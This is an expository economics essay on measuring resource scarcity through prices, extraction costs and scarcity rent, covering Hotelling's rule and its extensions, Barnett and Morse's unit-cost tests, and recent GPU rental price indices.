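# Prices as indicators of resource scarcity, from Hotelling's rule to the market for AI inputs

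## What a scarcity indicator is: price, cost and rent

A scarcity indicator is a measurable series, such as a price, a cost or a rent, that economists take as a sign that a resource is becoming harder to obtain relative to demand. The idea comes from natural resource economists, who applied it to farmland, timber, metals and fuels. In the 2020s, analysts began to apply it to AI inputs. In every case, the question is whether a market series can show that a resource is running short before its use has to fall.

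*On Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity* (Fisher, 1977) starts from the ordinary economic meaning of scarcity: buyers want more of a good than sellers offer at some benchmark price, such as today's, so competition pushes the price up. Public debate more often relies on a physical measure, known reserves divided by yearly consumption, which gives the number of years left. Fisher objected that reserves are not really a physical quantity, because the term covers only known deposits that miners can extract at a profit at current prices. Reserves therefore grow with new discoveries and with techniques that make poor ore worth mining. Even the figures for coal, which are less uncertain than those for oil, depend on a rather arbitrary minimum seam thickness.

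A low stock does not necessarily matter much, either. Joseph Stiglitz, in a chapter of Smith's *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), listed the conditions for a meaningful resource problem. Supply must be small relative to current use, and users must be unable to renew or recycle the material. Production must also require it, with no other input, more efficient technique or future invention able to replace it. A price can rise for years even when several of these conditions are not met.

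### Three indicators and one equation

Economists have mostly used three indicators, and Krautkraemer (2005), in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, linked them in one line:

P = C + λ

Here P is the price of a unit of the extracted resource, and C is its marginal extraction cost, the cost of extracting one more unit. The difference, λ, is the scarcity rent, which is the value of one more unit left in the ground. Economists also call it user cost, royalty or net price.

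Fisher derived the same relation from the choices of a competitive mine owner. An extra tonne dug today brings in the price and costs some labour and capital. It also leaves one tonne less to sell later. The owner therefore stops digging where

P = W / f<sub>E</sub> + q

W is the cost of one unit of effort (a bundle of labour and capital), f<sub>E</sub> is the extra output from one more unit of effort, and q is the future profit lost by having one tonne less. If a crew costs $400 a day and an extra crew-day yields five more tonnes, marginal cost, W/f<sub>E</sub>, is $80 a tonne. An owner who ignored future profit would keep digging until price equalled marginal cost. An owner who takes q into account stops sooner, while price is still above marginal cost, so the gap appears even when no seller can influence the price.

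Price, cost and rent can move in different directions. Suppose every tonne of a hypothetical metal costs the same to extract at a given date, so that average and marginal cost are equal. Over ten years, better machinery lowers that cost, while owners come to expect more for the ore they still hold.

| Per tonne | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction cost | $80 | $50 |
| Scarcity rent | $20 | $33 |
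| Real price | $100 | $83 |
| General price index | 100 | 150 |
| Money price | $100 | $124.50 |

Someone tracking costs would conclude that the metal had become much easier to get, and someone tracking real prices would agree, though less strongly. Meanwhile, the ore in the ground has gained 65 percent in value. The real price falls whenever cost falls by more dollars than the rent gains, as it does here ($30 against $13). The price cannot keep falling forever, because cost cannot fall below zero and the rent can keep growing, but it may start rising long after the rent does.

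The last two rows of the table introduce the deflator, the general price index used to convert a money price into a real price. Dividing $124.50 by 1.5 gives $83, a fall of 17 percent. If the chosen index had risen by only 20 percent over the decade, the real price would have been about $104, a small rise instead of a fall. Neumayer (2000), in *Scarce or Abundant?*, noted that real resource prices can follow quite different trends depending on whether the deflator covers factor inputs, intermediate goods or final goods and services.

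Unit cost is the labour, or labour and capital, used to produce one unit of a resource. The case for it is that producers tend to work the best deposits first, so each later unit should take more effort. But unit cost leaves out demand. Krautkraemer pointed out that if demand grows faster than cost falls, unit cost falsely suggests that the resource is becoming more plentiful. He also noted that cost can rise while new substitutes make the resource less important. Fisher added that, in theory, unit cost can stay low and stable until the resource is exhausted, because it takes no account of the future. In practice he expected it to rise as a stock shrinks, since mine shafts go deeper and oil wells lose pressure.

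Scarcity rent does reflect expectations about the future, but hardly anyone can observe it because owners seldom sell a deposit as a bare stock of ore. Neumayer described the real price as a good proxy for rent if marginal cost stays roughly constant, but in the table it does not. The real price is also a weak proxy if the raw material makes up a small part of the cost of the traded product, as bauxite does in aluminium.

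Economists disagree about which indicator is best. Brown and Field (1978), in *Implications of Alternative Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*, preferred rent, or the marginal cost of discovering new deposits as a proxy for it, and warned that in some important cases no good indicator may exist. Fisher thought price was probably the best measure, partly because rent can fall as a stock runs down if extraction costs rise steeply enough. Some of the disagreement is about whether "the resource" means ore in the ground, for which rent is the natural measure, or metal delivered to a factory, for which price is.

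### What kind of limit

The indicators also behave differently depending on why the resource is scarce. In *The Measurement of Change in Natural Resource Economic Scarcity*, Barnett (1961) distinguished two kinds of scarcity, which he named after the classical economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo. Malthusian scarcity means the total amount of a resource is fixed. Returns to labour and capital stay constant until the whole resource is in use, then diminish. Ricardian scarcity means the amount is unlimited but the quality steadily falls, so returns diminish from the start. Barnett treated depletion, the using up of a resource over time, separately. Depletion does no economic harm while good material remains plentiful, only once one of the two scarcities exists or depletion has itself caused one.

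Both of Barnett's static cases concern how much of a resource there is. For AI inputs, it matters just as much whether the limit is on a stock or a yearly flow. An oil field is a stock, so each barrel burned this year leaves one fewer for later. A chip factory's output is a flow. Running the factory at full capacity this year takes nothing from next year's production, and an idle machine hour can't be saved for later. Scarcity rent arises because owners of a stock can choose between selling now and selling later, a choice that machine owners don't have with their machines' hours.

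Machines can temporarily earn more than they cost to supply. Suppose that an hour of computing on a new machine costs $2, including a share of the purchase price, and that new machines take a year to arrive. If demand jumps, users may bid the hourly rental rate up to $3. The extra dollar is a quasi-rent, the temporary surplus earned by existing equipment while new capacity is being built. It shrinks as new machines are delivered. Scarcity rent also appears as a price above cost, but it comes from a fixed stock that new deliveries can't enlarge, so the forecast is that it will grow.

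A constraint is binding if it keeps buyers from using as much of an input as they would if the price were just the cost of producing more. Suppose a local grid can carry 100 megawatts to data centres. This limit binds if the data centres would use 130 megawatts at the cost of generating the power, but not if they would use only 80. A constraint's shadow price is the value of relaxing it by one unit, which here is what users would pay for one more megawatt, minus the cost of generating it. If the constraint doesn't bind, its shadow price is zero. Fisher's q is also a shadow price, that of the finite stock of ore.

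The market price includes the shadow price only if it is free to move. Where a regulator sets the tariff, or a seller rations supplies among customers at list price, the constraint produces a queue, and the price can stay the same while the shortage gets worse.

### Why a price rise does not identify its cause

Suppose the real price of the invented metal rises from $100 to $130. The price alone doesn't identify the cause. Buyers may want more of the metal. A strike, an embargo or a delayed factory may have temporarily restricted supply. Sellers with market power, meaning enough of total output to influence the price, may be holding some back. Or depletion may have made extraction more expensive or raised the value of what remains. We can learn much about the long run only if depletion caused the increase.

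Sales quantities help a little in identifying why a price rose, because stronger demand usually raises sales too, while the other three causes lower them. But quantities cannot distinguish those three causes from one another, and the test fails when producers are already at full capacity, because extra demand then raises only the price.

Subtracting marginal cost from price does not isolate scarcity rent either. If the price is $130 and the marginal cost is $80, the $50 difference could be scarcity rent on a dwindling stock, quasi-rent on equipment in short supply, the margin of a cartel (a group of sellers who restrict output together), or a mixture of these. To tell which, an economist needs evidence from outside the price series, such as how fast new capacity is arriving, who controls output, and what buyers pay for undeveloped reserves.

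Oil in the 1970s is the standard example. Its price quadrupled after 1973, when OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, boycotted the United States and the Netherlands. But resource prices had begun to rise before 1970, as Krautkraemer noted, so the embargo cannot be the whole explanation. According to Neumayer, Margaret Slade in 1982 and Hall and Hall in 1984 attributed part of the oil price rise to growing scarcity as well as to OPEC's power. Extraction costs for American coal and petroleum rose in that decade, which supported Hall and Hall's view, but Krautkraemer replied that market power could account for this too. When a cartel holds back cheap oil, buyers turn to more expensive wells elsewhere, and the average extraction cost rises without any change in what lies underground.

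The opposite error is to take a flat price as proof that a resource is plentiful. The table above gives one reason not to do this. Another is that resource prices usually leave out environmental damage. Fisher observed that a resource's private cost can fall while its cost to society does not.

### From Hotelling to GPU indices

People worried about resource scarcity long before they had indicators of it. Malthus wrote about food and land in 1798, and Stanley Jevons wrote about Britain's coal in 1865. The modern theory dates from 1931, when Harold Hotelling showed that scarcity rent rises at the rate of interest in a competitive market where the stock is known and extraction costs do not depend on how much is left.

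Systematic measurement came three decades later. After the Second World War the American government worried about materials for defence, and a presidential commission of 1950–1952 led in part to the founding of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Two economists working with the institute, Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse, published *Scarcity and Growth* in 1963. *Scarcity and Growth* tested the scarcity doctrine against American extraction costs since 1870. Barnett had complained two years earlier that economists treated the doctrine as a fact needing no proof.

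Interest revived in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, predicted that exhaustion of minerals and fuels would end economic growth, and the oil shock followed a year later. Robert Solow, Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal and Stiglitz brought exhaustible resources into mainstream growth theory in 1974. Resources for the Future held a forum on measuring scarcity in 1976, and much of the argument over price, cost and rent dates from those years.

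The counterpart for AI is very recent. In May 2025 the market data company Silicon Data (2025) launched what it called the first daily index of rental prices for GPUs, the graphics processing units that train and run AI models. It covered only Nvidia's H100 chip. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *The Great GPU Shortage*, added an index of one-year H100 rentals in 2026. *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) reported that exchanges then began working with index providers to create futures, contracts that fix a price now for a later date. The American exchange company CME Group planned to start trading them on 5 October, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Regulatory approval did not come in time, according to Campbell in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. In mid-November other exchanges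 were still seeking permission to list compute futures, as Srinivasan (2026) noted in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*.

People now watch AI input prices partly because companies that train and run models increasingly plan their budgets around the cost of computing, as the index provider CF Benchmarks observed. They also watch because AI progress depends on chips, memory, electricity and data, and a price that rose early enough would signal a limit on one of these before progress slowed.

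## Hotelling's rule and the price paths it predicts

Harold Hotelling, an American statistician and economist, published "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources" in 1931. *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling* (Gaudet, 2007) gives two reasons why he wrote it. He was responding to the American conservation movement, which wanted the government to regulate the extraction of exhaustible resources. He also thought that static economic theory, which describes a market at a single moment, could not handle a good that people use up over time. By Hotelling's later account, the *Economic Journal* rejected the paper because its mathematics was too difficult. Few economists took it up before the 1970s, and Barnett and Morse gave it only a passing reference in 1963. After the oil price jumps of 1973–74 and 1979–80, forecasters routinely used his result to project oil prices, as Schmidt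 noted in *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?* (1988).

### The owner's choice between selling now and later

Suppose a mine owner can sell a tonne of metal for $100 after spending $80 to extract it, so the scarcity rent is $20. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an owner who extracts the tonne now and lends out the $20 will have $21 in a year, while one who waits will have whatever the rent is by then.

If owners expect next year's rent to be more than $21, they hold ore back. Today's price rises, and the extra ore they plan to sell next year lowers the price they can expect then. If they expect less than $21, they dig faster, and the two prices move the other way. Owners stop shifting sales between the years only when they expect a rent of exactly $21. The same reasoning applies to any two dates, so at every moment

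(dλ/dt)/λ = r, where λ = P − C

In Hotelling's rule, P is price, C is marginal extraction cost, r is the interest rate, and dλ/dt is how fast the rent changes. If P and C are in real terms, r must be the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

The rule applies to the rent, and the price follows from it. If C stays constant, each dollar added to the rent adds a dollar to the price, so the price rises by rλ dollars a year. As a percentage, that is

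(dP/dt)/P = r(1 − C/P)

In the example, the price rises by only 1 percent a year at first because the rent makes up a fifth of it. As the rent grows, it makes up more of the price, and price growth gradually approaches 5 percent a year.

Gaudet treated the rule as a special case of what makes people willing to hold any asset. An asset's return can come from what it produces, a change in its physical condition, or a rise in its value. A machine, for example, produces goods and wears out. Ore in the ground produces nothing, and in the simplest case its condition does not change, so its whole return has to come from a rise in value. Most of the extensions below give the owner some other return or change how the rent relates to the price.

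### How the stock fixes the starting price

Hotelling's rule sets how fast the rent grows but not its starting level, which depends on the total stock. Schmidt explained how to find that level by trial and error. The analyst picks a starting price, lets it grow as the rule requires, reads from the demand curve how much buyers take at each date, and adds up the purchases. The starting price was too low if the purchases exceed the stock, and too high if some of the resource is left over. At the right starting price, the last unit sells just as the price reaches the choke price, the level at which buyers stop buying altogether.

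A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose people want a resource in only two periods. In each, demand is P = 10 − q, where q is the quantity sold. Owners hold 10 units, extraction costs nothing, and the interest rate between the periods is 10 percent. At a starting price of 4, buyers take 6 units, the price then rises to 4.40, and they want 5.6 more, which makes 11.6 in all. At a starting price of 5, they take 5 units and then 4.5, leaving half a unit unsold. The answer lies between the two. Selling exactly 10 units means that

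(10 − P<sub>1</sub>) + (10 − P<sub>2</sub>) = 10

so the two prices add up to 10. The rule requires P<sub>2</sub> = 1.1 × P<sub>1</sub>, which gives 2.1 × P<sub>1</sub> = 10. The first price is therefore 4.76 and the second 5.24.

If each unit costs 2 to extract, the prices must still add up to 10, but the rent, P − 2, now grows by 10 percent instead of the price. The rent rises from 2.86 to 3.14, while the price rises by only 5.9 percent, from 4.86 to 5.14. The extraction cost hardly raises the first price because owners absorb most of the cost through lower rent.

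| Stock | Extraction cost | First price | Second price | Rise in price | Rise in rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.76 | 5.24 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 4.86 | 5.14 | 5.9% | 10% |
| 8 | 0 | 5.71 | 6.29 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 5.81 | 6.19 | 6.6% | 10% |

The lower half of the table shows what happens if owners learn at the outset that there are only 8 units. With no extraction cost, the first price rises 20 percent, from 4.76 to 5.71. The mines could still supply as much as before in the first period, but owners sell less because each remaining unit will be worth more later. This is the theoretical case for treating price as an early warning of scarcity. But the warning depends on when owners learn of the shortfall. If they learn of it only after selling 5.24 units in the first period, just 2.76 remain, and the second price is 7.24 instead of 5.24.

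Today's price can also change when the stock does not. If the same demand continued in every later period, the price of the original 10 units would start at 6.55, and the stock would last for five periods. In the two-period case, an interest rate of 20 percent would lower the first price to 4.55 and raise the second to 5.45, because owners would be keener to have their money early.

Fear of expropriation works like a higher interest rate, because an owner who may lose a deposit gains less from waiting. Gaudet described how the economists Johany and Mead applied this to oil in 1979. They argued that the foreign companies with concessions in the Middle East pumped faster as nationalisation became more likely. Once the host governments had secure control, by 1973, leaving oil in the ground became more attractive again. On this account, the oil price quadrupled more because ownership had changed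 hands than because OPEC acted as a cartel.

Hotelling argued that a competitive market uses up an exhaustible resource at the socially best rate, provided that the interest rate equals the rate at which society discounts the future and there are no market failures, such as unpriced pollution or incomplete property rights (*On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule*, 2009). Nordhaus (1973) argued that for prices to be proper indicators of scarcity to society, traders in 1973 would have needed futures markets for petroleum and coal in the year 2000. They would also have needed insurance against the chance that breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, never became economic.

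### Costs that rise with depletion

Because mining companies tend to work the best ore first, leaving a tonne in the ground gives its owner a second return, in the form of lower costs later. Write s for this saving in dollars per year. It equals yearly extraction multiplied by the amount that one extra tonne of remaining stock takes off marginal cost. The rule becomes

dλ/dt = rλ − s

With a rent of $20 and an interest rate of 5 percent, owners need a return of $1 a year. If the saving is 40 cents, the rent has to rise by only 60 cents, or 3 percent. If the saving is more than $1, the rent falls. Fisher had this case in mind when he warned against relying on rent as an indicator.

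The price equation, however, gains no new term. Depletion raises marginal cost by s each year, and the rent grows by s less than it otherwise would, so the two cancel when added together:

dP/dt = s + (rλ − s) = rλ

Depletion can slow the growth of the price by reducing λ, but it cannot make the price fall. Schmidt reached the same conclusion, noting that with a known stock and no technical progress, the price falls only if it is below marginal cost, in which case owners would not produce.

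Separate deposits with different costs give a similar result, but they make rent awkward to measure. Suppose metal sells for $100 a tonne, and one deposit costs $40 a tonne to mine while another costs $70. The rent on the cheaper ore is $60, so at 5 percent interest it must rise to $63 next year, which takes the price to $103. The owner of the more expensive deposit would clear $30 a tonne now or $33 next year, a gain of 10 percent, so waiting is better than selling now and earning interest.

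When the cheap ore runs out, production moves to the expensive deposit and marginal cost jumps by $30. The gap between price and marginal cost shrinks by $30, although the price keeps rising smoothly. Gaudet pointed out that the rent measured across such a switch grows more slowly than the interest rate, even though the value of each deposit grows at the interest rate until its ore runs out.

### Exploration

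Hotelling assumed that resource owners have a fixed stock and know its size from the beginning, but real mining companies search for more. In Robert Pindyck's 1978 model, companies can add to their reserves through exploration, though the same effort yields smaller and smaller discoveries over time. Extraction in the model costs less when reserves are large.

Let D be yearly discoveries, and let m be the amount by which one more unit of reserves lowers marginal cost. The cost increase due to extraction cancels out as before, which leaves

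dP/dt = rλ − mD

An industry that starts with small reserves has a lot to gain from exploring. In its early years mD is larger than rλ, so reserves and output grow while the price falls. Later, discoveries dwindle and the price starts to rise. The price therefore follows a U-shaped path because reserves grow and then decline, even if technology does not improve.

In that model companies foresee how exploration will go. An unexpected discovery lowers the price at once. In the two-period example, news that the stock is 10 units instead of 8 lowers the first price from 5.71 to 4.76. Suppose that a rent of $20 grows at 5 percent for ten years, reaching about $33, and then a large discovery lowers it to $20 again. If this happens every ten years, the rent follows Hotelling's rule almost all the time but has no upward trend. Gaudet offered repeated upward revisions of reserves as one explanation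 for flat resource prices.

### Technical change and the U-shaped path

Barnett and Morse found that extraction costs had fallen over many decades, while Hotelling's theory predicted rising prices. Slade (1982), in *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*, tried to reconcile the two. She divided the price into three parts:

P = h(g) + k(t) + λ

The first part, h(g), is the cost that depends on ore grade, and it rises as companies move to poorer ore. The second, k(t), is the cost that depends on technology, and it falls over time. The third is the scarcity rent. In the equation for the change in price, h cancels out, as the depletion saving did above, and the price changes at the rate dk/dt + rλ, where dk/dt is negative.

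Gaudet wrote a version in which technology lowers marginal cost by a constant proportion each year. Calling that proportion a,

(dP/dt)/P = r(1 − C/P) − a(C/P)

Price growth is a weighted average of the interest rate, r, and the rate of cost decline, a, with a counted as negative. The weights are the shares of rent and cost in the price. The price stops falling when cost makes up r/(r + a) of it.

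In a hypothetical example, a metal's cost starts at $90 and falls by 2 percent a year, while its rent starts at $10 and rises by 5 percent a year, both compounded continuously.

| Year | Cost | Rent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90.0 | $10.0 | $100.0 |
| 10 | $73.7 | $16.5 | $90.2 |
| 18 | $62.8 | $24.6 | $87.4 |
| 25 | $54.6 | $34.9 | $89.5 |
| 34 | $45.6 | $54.7 | $100.3 |
| 50 | $33.1 | $121.8 | $154.9 |

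The price falls for about 18 years and returns to its starting level after about 34. At its lowest point, the price is almost 13 percent below where it began, while the rent has risen to nearly two and a half times its initial value.

How long the fall lasts depends heavily on the rent's initial share of the price. If the metal had begun with a rent of $2 and a cost of $98, the price would have fallen for more than 42 years and returned to its starting level after about 73. A steadily growing rent is therefore consistent with a price decline lasting two generations, but not with a permanent decline.

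Slade illustrated the argument with copper. Between 1900 and the 1970s, the average grade of ore mined in the United States fell from about 5 percent copper to 0.7 percent. Ignoring losses in processing, the ore needed to produce a tonne of copper rose from 20 tonnes to more than 140. Yet the real price fell until about 1940. Large earth-moving machines made it possible to strip-mine very poor ore, and froth flotation, which uses bubbles to lift mineral particles away from crushed rock, made that ore cheap to concentrate. The industry had largely switched to these methods by 1940 and found no comparable technology afterwards, so declining grades became the main influence on cost.

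Slade suggested that metals may be at different points on the same kind of U-shaped price curve. Aluminium, a modern metal with abundant ore, spent most of its history on the falling side. Lead and zinc were near the flat bottom, where modest technical advances roughly offset modest declines in ore grade. Tin, which people have mined since ancient times, was on the rising side, partly because flotation did not suit its ores. Slade called the model simple and naive because it left out taxes, price controls, environmental rules and market structure. Later statistical tests cast doubt on the U-shapes she found.

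The copper story also shows a weakness in the smooth curve. Technology improved in a few large steps rather than at a constant rate, and nobody in 1940 could be sure that another was not coming. In the theory, the price turns upward because the rent has grown large, but in Slade's account of copper, it turned because cost had stopped falling. The difference matters when a price begins to rise, because a new method could make cost fall again but would only postpone the effect of a growing rent.

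### Durable metals and recycling

Oil and coal are used up when burned, but copper in a cable carries current for decades. Gaudet observed that seven of the ten minerals whose prices he examined were durable in this sense. Buyers of a durable metal mainly want a stock of it in use. Once they have most of what they want, they need new supplies only to replace losses or keep up with growth.

Someone who owns metal above ground earns a return from the services it provides. Let v be the yearly value of the services from one tonne, and d the fraction lost each year to wear. For owners to be willing to hold the metal,

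(dP/dt)/P = r + d − v/P

If a tonne of metal costs $100, interest is 5 percent, yearly losses are 1 percent, and the metal's services are worth $8 a year, the price must fall by 2 percent a year. If it fell more slowly, holding metal would earn more than lending money. The rent on ore below ground still has to rise by 5 percent a year.

Both can be true if marginal cost is falling. Levhari and Pindyck showed in 1981 how this can happen without any new technology. They assumed that marginal cost depends on how fast companies mine. As the stock in use approaches the amount buyers want, mining slows down, and the last tonne each year becomes cheaper to extract. If n is the extra marginal cost of mining one more tonne a year, and x is yearly extraction,

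dP/dt = rλ + n(dx/dt)

The second term is negative while mining is slowing. With constant demand and a metal that never wears out, the price falls throughout, even though the metal is scarce and its rent follows Hotelling's rule. With some wear and growing demand, the price usually falls first and then rises.

Recycling extends the supply of a metal by only a finite amount, because some is lost in every round. If recyclers recover 80 percent each time, a tonne of mined copper provides at most five tonnes of use (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). Like a discovery of more ore, recycling lowers the starting price, but ore in the ground still has to earn its owner the rate of interest.

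### Monopoly

A competitive owner takes the price as given, but a monopolist lowers the price of all its units by selling one more. The monopolist's version of the rule therefore uses marginal revenue, the amount one more unit adds to total sales income, in place of price. Marginal revenue minus marginal cost rises at the rate of interest.

In the two-period example, with a stock of 8, no extraction cost and marginal revenue of 10 − 2q, a monopolist charges 5.95 in the first period and 6.05 in the second, whereas competing owners would charge 5.71 and 6.29. The monopolist's price is almost flat because it sells less in the first period and so has more left to sell in the second.

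Gaudet gave the general formula, which he took from work by Stiglitz in 1976. With η for the ratio of marginal revenue to price, and constant marginal cost,

(dP/dt)/P = r(1 − C/(ηP)) − (dη/dt)/η

Since η is less than one, the first term is smaller than under competition whenever there is an extraction cost. The second term slows the price rise further if η increases over time, as it will if buyers become more sensitive to price, for instance because they have found substitutes. The example has no extraction cost, so all the flattening comes from the second term.

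In the first period, price exceeds cost by 5.95, but one more unit of ore in the ground would be worth only 1.90 to the monopolist. Subtracting cost from price would therefore overstate the ore's value by a factor of about three.

Most real cases lie between the extremes, with a few large producers who watch one another's reserves. A company may then hold ore partly to influence its rivals, which adds another component to its return. Gaudet thought this might help explain flat prices but wrote that theorists could not yet say whether the component was positive or negative. Except in oil and, for many years, diamonds, attempts to form resource cartels have mostly failed or been short-lived.

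### A backstop

Nordhaus defined backstop technology in his 1973 study of energy. A backstop is a substitute available in effectively unlimited quantity at a known cost. If buyers can get the same service from it for b dollars, nobody will pay more than b for the exhaustible resource. The rent on the resource still grows at the same rate, but only until the resource's price reaches b.

On the date when buyers switch, T years from now, the price equals b and the rent equals b − C. With constant extraction cost, working backwards at the rate of interest gives today's price:

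P<sub>0</sub> = C + (b − C)e<sup>−rT</sup>

Suppose the resource costs $20 to extract, the backstop costs $100, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the switch to the backstop is 40 years away, the rent today is about $11 and the price about $31. If it is 20 years away, the price is about $49. The stock and the demand for it determine when the switch happens, so a smaller stock raises today's price by bringing the switch closer. In *The allocation of energy resources in the very long run*, Fouquet (2015) explained that energy producers' royalties in this model depend on the backstop's cost, the interest rate and the switching date. He compared the model with more than five hundred years of British energy prices.

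A backstop also lowers prices long before anyone uses it. In the two-period example with 8 units and no extraction cost, prices were 5.71 and 6.29. If a substitute becomes available in the second period at a cost of 6, the second-period price cannot exceed 6, so the first-period price has to be 6/1.1, or 5.45, almost 5 percent lower than without the substitute. Buyers then take 4.55 units in the first period, which leaves owners with 3.45. Buyers want 4 units in the second period, and the substitute supplies the remaining 0.55.

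The cap can also keep news about the stock from affecting prices. If there were 7 units instead of 8, both prices in this example would be the same, and the substitute would supply 1.55 units. The prices stay exactly the same only because the example has two dates. With more dates, a smaller stock would bring forward the switch to the substitute and raise today's price somewhat, though never above b.

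### What would contradict each version

Once an economist can choose among these versions, few price paths are impossible. Each version still rules something out.

| Version | Observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Known stock, constant cost, competition | A real price that is flat or falling while the real interest rate is positive |
| Costs that rise with depletion | A falling real price without any technical progress |
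| Foreseen exploration | A price that keeps falling after discoveries have dried up, with no cheaper technology |
| Steady technical change | A price that falls although cost makes up less than r/(r + a) of it |
| Durability | A price that falls while mining is speeding up, with no cheaper technology |
| Monopoly | No drop in the price when the monopoly breaks up into competing owners |
| Backstop | A price that stays above the cost of a substitute buyers can freely obtain, or does not react to news that the substitute will be cheaper |

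The simplest version of Hotelling's rule fits historical prices poorly. Gaudet looked at American prices for ten minerals up to 2004, with some series starting in 1870, and found that their average yearly change was not significantly different from zero. Schmidt mentioned the defence that real interest rates were also close to zero for much of that time, but he was not persuaded. Durability alone does not seem to explain the prices either. Schmidt noted that consumption of the minerals he studied had risen, whereas the pure durability model produces a falling price through a slowdown in mining.

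Gaudet argued that flat prices do not invalidate Hotelling's rule, because the rule concerns the return on ore in the ground, and a price series leaves out much of that return. The argument is sound, but it means the rule is hard to test with prices alone. To test it directly, economists have had to estimate rents and check whether the rent, plus any saving in future costs, grows at the rate of interest.

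Surprise discoveries are the most convenient defence of the rule, since a long enough series of them can explain almost any price path. But if reserves have turned out larger than expected for several decades, owners will start to expect this to continue and build it into the price, after which a typical discovery no longer lowers it. A price that falls for a century therefore requires either a century of surprises in the same direction or a long decline in extraction costs. Records of the labour and capital used in mining can show whether costs really declined.

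## Barnett and Morse's test: the cost of extraction

In *Scarcity and Growth*, Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse (1963) measured how much labour and capital American farmers, miners, loggers and fishing crews used per unit of output from 1870 to 1957. Krautkraemer noted that in those years the population grew fourfold, total output twentyfold and the use of minerals fortyfold. This growth in demand made the period a good test of the classical idea that costs rise as producers turn to poorer land and ore.

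The book tested two versions of the scarcity doctrine. The strong hypothesis is that the labour and capital needed per unit of extractive output rise over time. The weak hypothesis allows for technical progress throughout the economy, so unit costs in extraction may fall, but they should fall more slowly than elsewhere.

### The reasoning behind the weak hypothesis

In his 1961 paper, Barnett explained why a test of the strong hypothesis would not be enough. Output per worker in American extraction had grown by 1.5 to 2 percent a year since 1870, and extraction's share of the labour force had fallen from about 56 percent in 1880 to 14 percent in 1955. These figures contradict the strong hypothesis that each unit of output took more and more work. But scarcity could still have held the economy back, because better machinery or larger-scale production could have outweighed the effect of worse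 land and ore.

Barnett and van Muiswinkel (1980), in *Minerals Scarcity and Economic Change*, illustrated scarcity with two imaginary countries that differ only in how much high-grade ore they have. For a thousand years they develop identically. Then miners in the country with less begin to run out of the best ore and turn to poorer deposits. Minerals become more expensive there relative to other goods, and wages and total output fall below those of the other country. The effect of scarcity is the difference between the two countries, which would remain even if improving technology kept lowering mining costs in both.

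No real economy has such a twin. Barnett therefore used industries that depend little on natural resources as a stand-in. The comparison comes down to a ratio:

relative unit cost = (L + K)/O in extraction ÷ (L + K)/O in the rest of the economy

L is labour, K is capital and O is output, with labour and capital weighted by their importance. If technical progress, economies of scale and changes in demand affect both sectors equally, the ratio changes only when resource conditions change, so a rising ratio means growing scarcity. The same reasoning applies to prices if wages and other input prices move in step in the two sectors and competition keeps prices equal to costs. Barnett called these assumptions strenuous and listed many ways they could fail, including farm price supports, tax breaks for mining, and cheaper transport.

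### The first trial

Barnett made a first attempt in the 1961 paper, comparing extraction with the whole economy. He used data from Potter and Christy's *Employment and Output in the Natural Resource Industries, 1870-1955* (1961), which spliced together many separate series. The choice of price weights hardly affected the results for minerals, whose output grew by 4.3 percent a year at 1902 prices and 4.4 percent at 1954 prices. The early timber figures were less reliable because, for years before 1899, Potter and Christy had to assume that output of miscellaneous wood products, about a quarter of timber output in 1899, moved with lumber output.

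Between 1870 and 1956, the price of extractive goods rose by roughly 10 percent relative to wholesale prices in general. Barnett considered this weak evidence of scarcity. Relative prices had moved at least that much in the short term almost twenty times, mostly because of business cycles, weather and wars, so the result depended heavily on the dates chosen. His index would have shown a rise of 35 percent if it had ended in 1945, and a fall of 12 percent if it had ended in 1932.

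The timing of the price changes did not fit the scarcity hypothesis well either. Relative prices fell by 13 percent from 1870 to 1900, rose by 31 percent from 1900 to 1929, and fell by 2 percent from 1929 to 1956. If scarcity increases as a country grows, upward pressure on prices should have been strongest in the last period. Agriculture also still accounted for about 60 percent of extractive output in the 1950s, so the overall figures mostly reflected farm prices.

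The result for minerals was more ambiguous. Their relative price was 5 to 10 percent lower in 1956 than in 1870, but about 50 percent higher than in 1900. Almost all of that increase came in a single step around the First World War, with no clear trend before or after. Barnett thought depletion would have produced a steadier rise, and suspected that the cause was a change in how the industry was organised. Labour productivity in mining had also grown faster than in the economy as a whole, which was evidence against scarcity.

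Only timber supported the scarcity hypothesis on both measures. Its relative price quadrupled between 1870 and 1955, rising in every decade, although output was no higher than at the turn of the century. Labour per unit of timber, relative to labour per unit of national output, also quadrupled between 1880 and 1950. In 1910, Gifford Pinchot, a leader of the conservation movement, had predicted a timber famine. Barnett observed that Pinchot had been right about prices but wrong that economic disaster would follow.

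In a comment published with Barnett's paper, the economist William Vickrey objected to the price test itself. He argued that, with perfect foresight, the price of an ore deposit rises at the rate of interest whether the mineral is rare or plentiful. He imagined a product selling for $5, made from good ore that costs $2 to process or poor ore that costs $4. When the good ore runs out, the owner's royalty falls from $3 to $1. At 5 percent interest, the product's price then needs to rise by only 5 cents a year instead of 15. The move to poorer ore therefore slows the price rise, the opposite of what the weak hypothesis predicts. Vickrey's argument assumes constant technology and a known stock, so it does little to explain the real record, but it shows that a small price increase is not by itself evidence of abundance.

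### The results by sector

Barnett and Morse put more weight on unit cost in their 1963 study. Krautkraemer reprinted their index numbers, some of which appear below. The first column covers 1870–1900 as a whole, and the base is 1929 = 100.

| | 1870–1900 | 1919 | 1937 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour and capital per unit of output** | | | | |
| Rest of the economy | 136 | 118 | 102 | 68 |
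| Agriculture | 132 | 114 | 93 | 66 |
| Minerals | 211 | 164 | 80 | 47 |
| **Labour per unit of output** | | | | |
| Rest of the economy | 162 | 126 | 103 | 69 |
| Agriculture | 151 | 115 | 92 | 53 |
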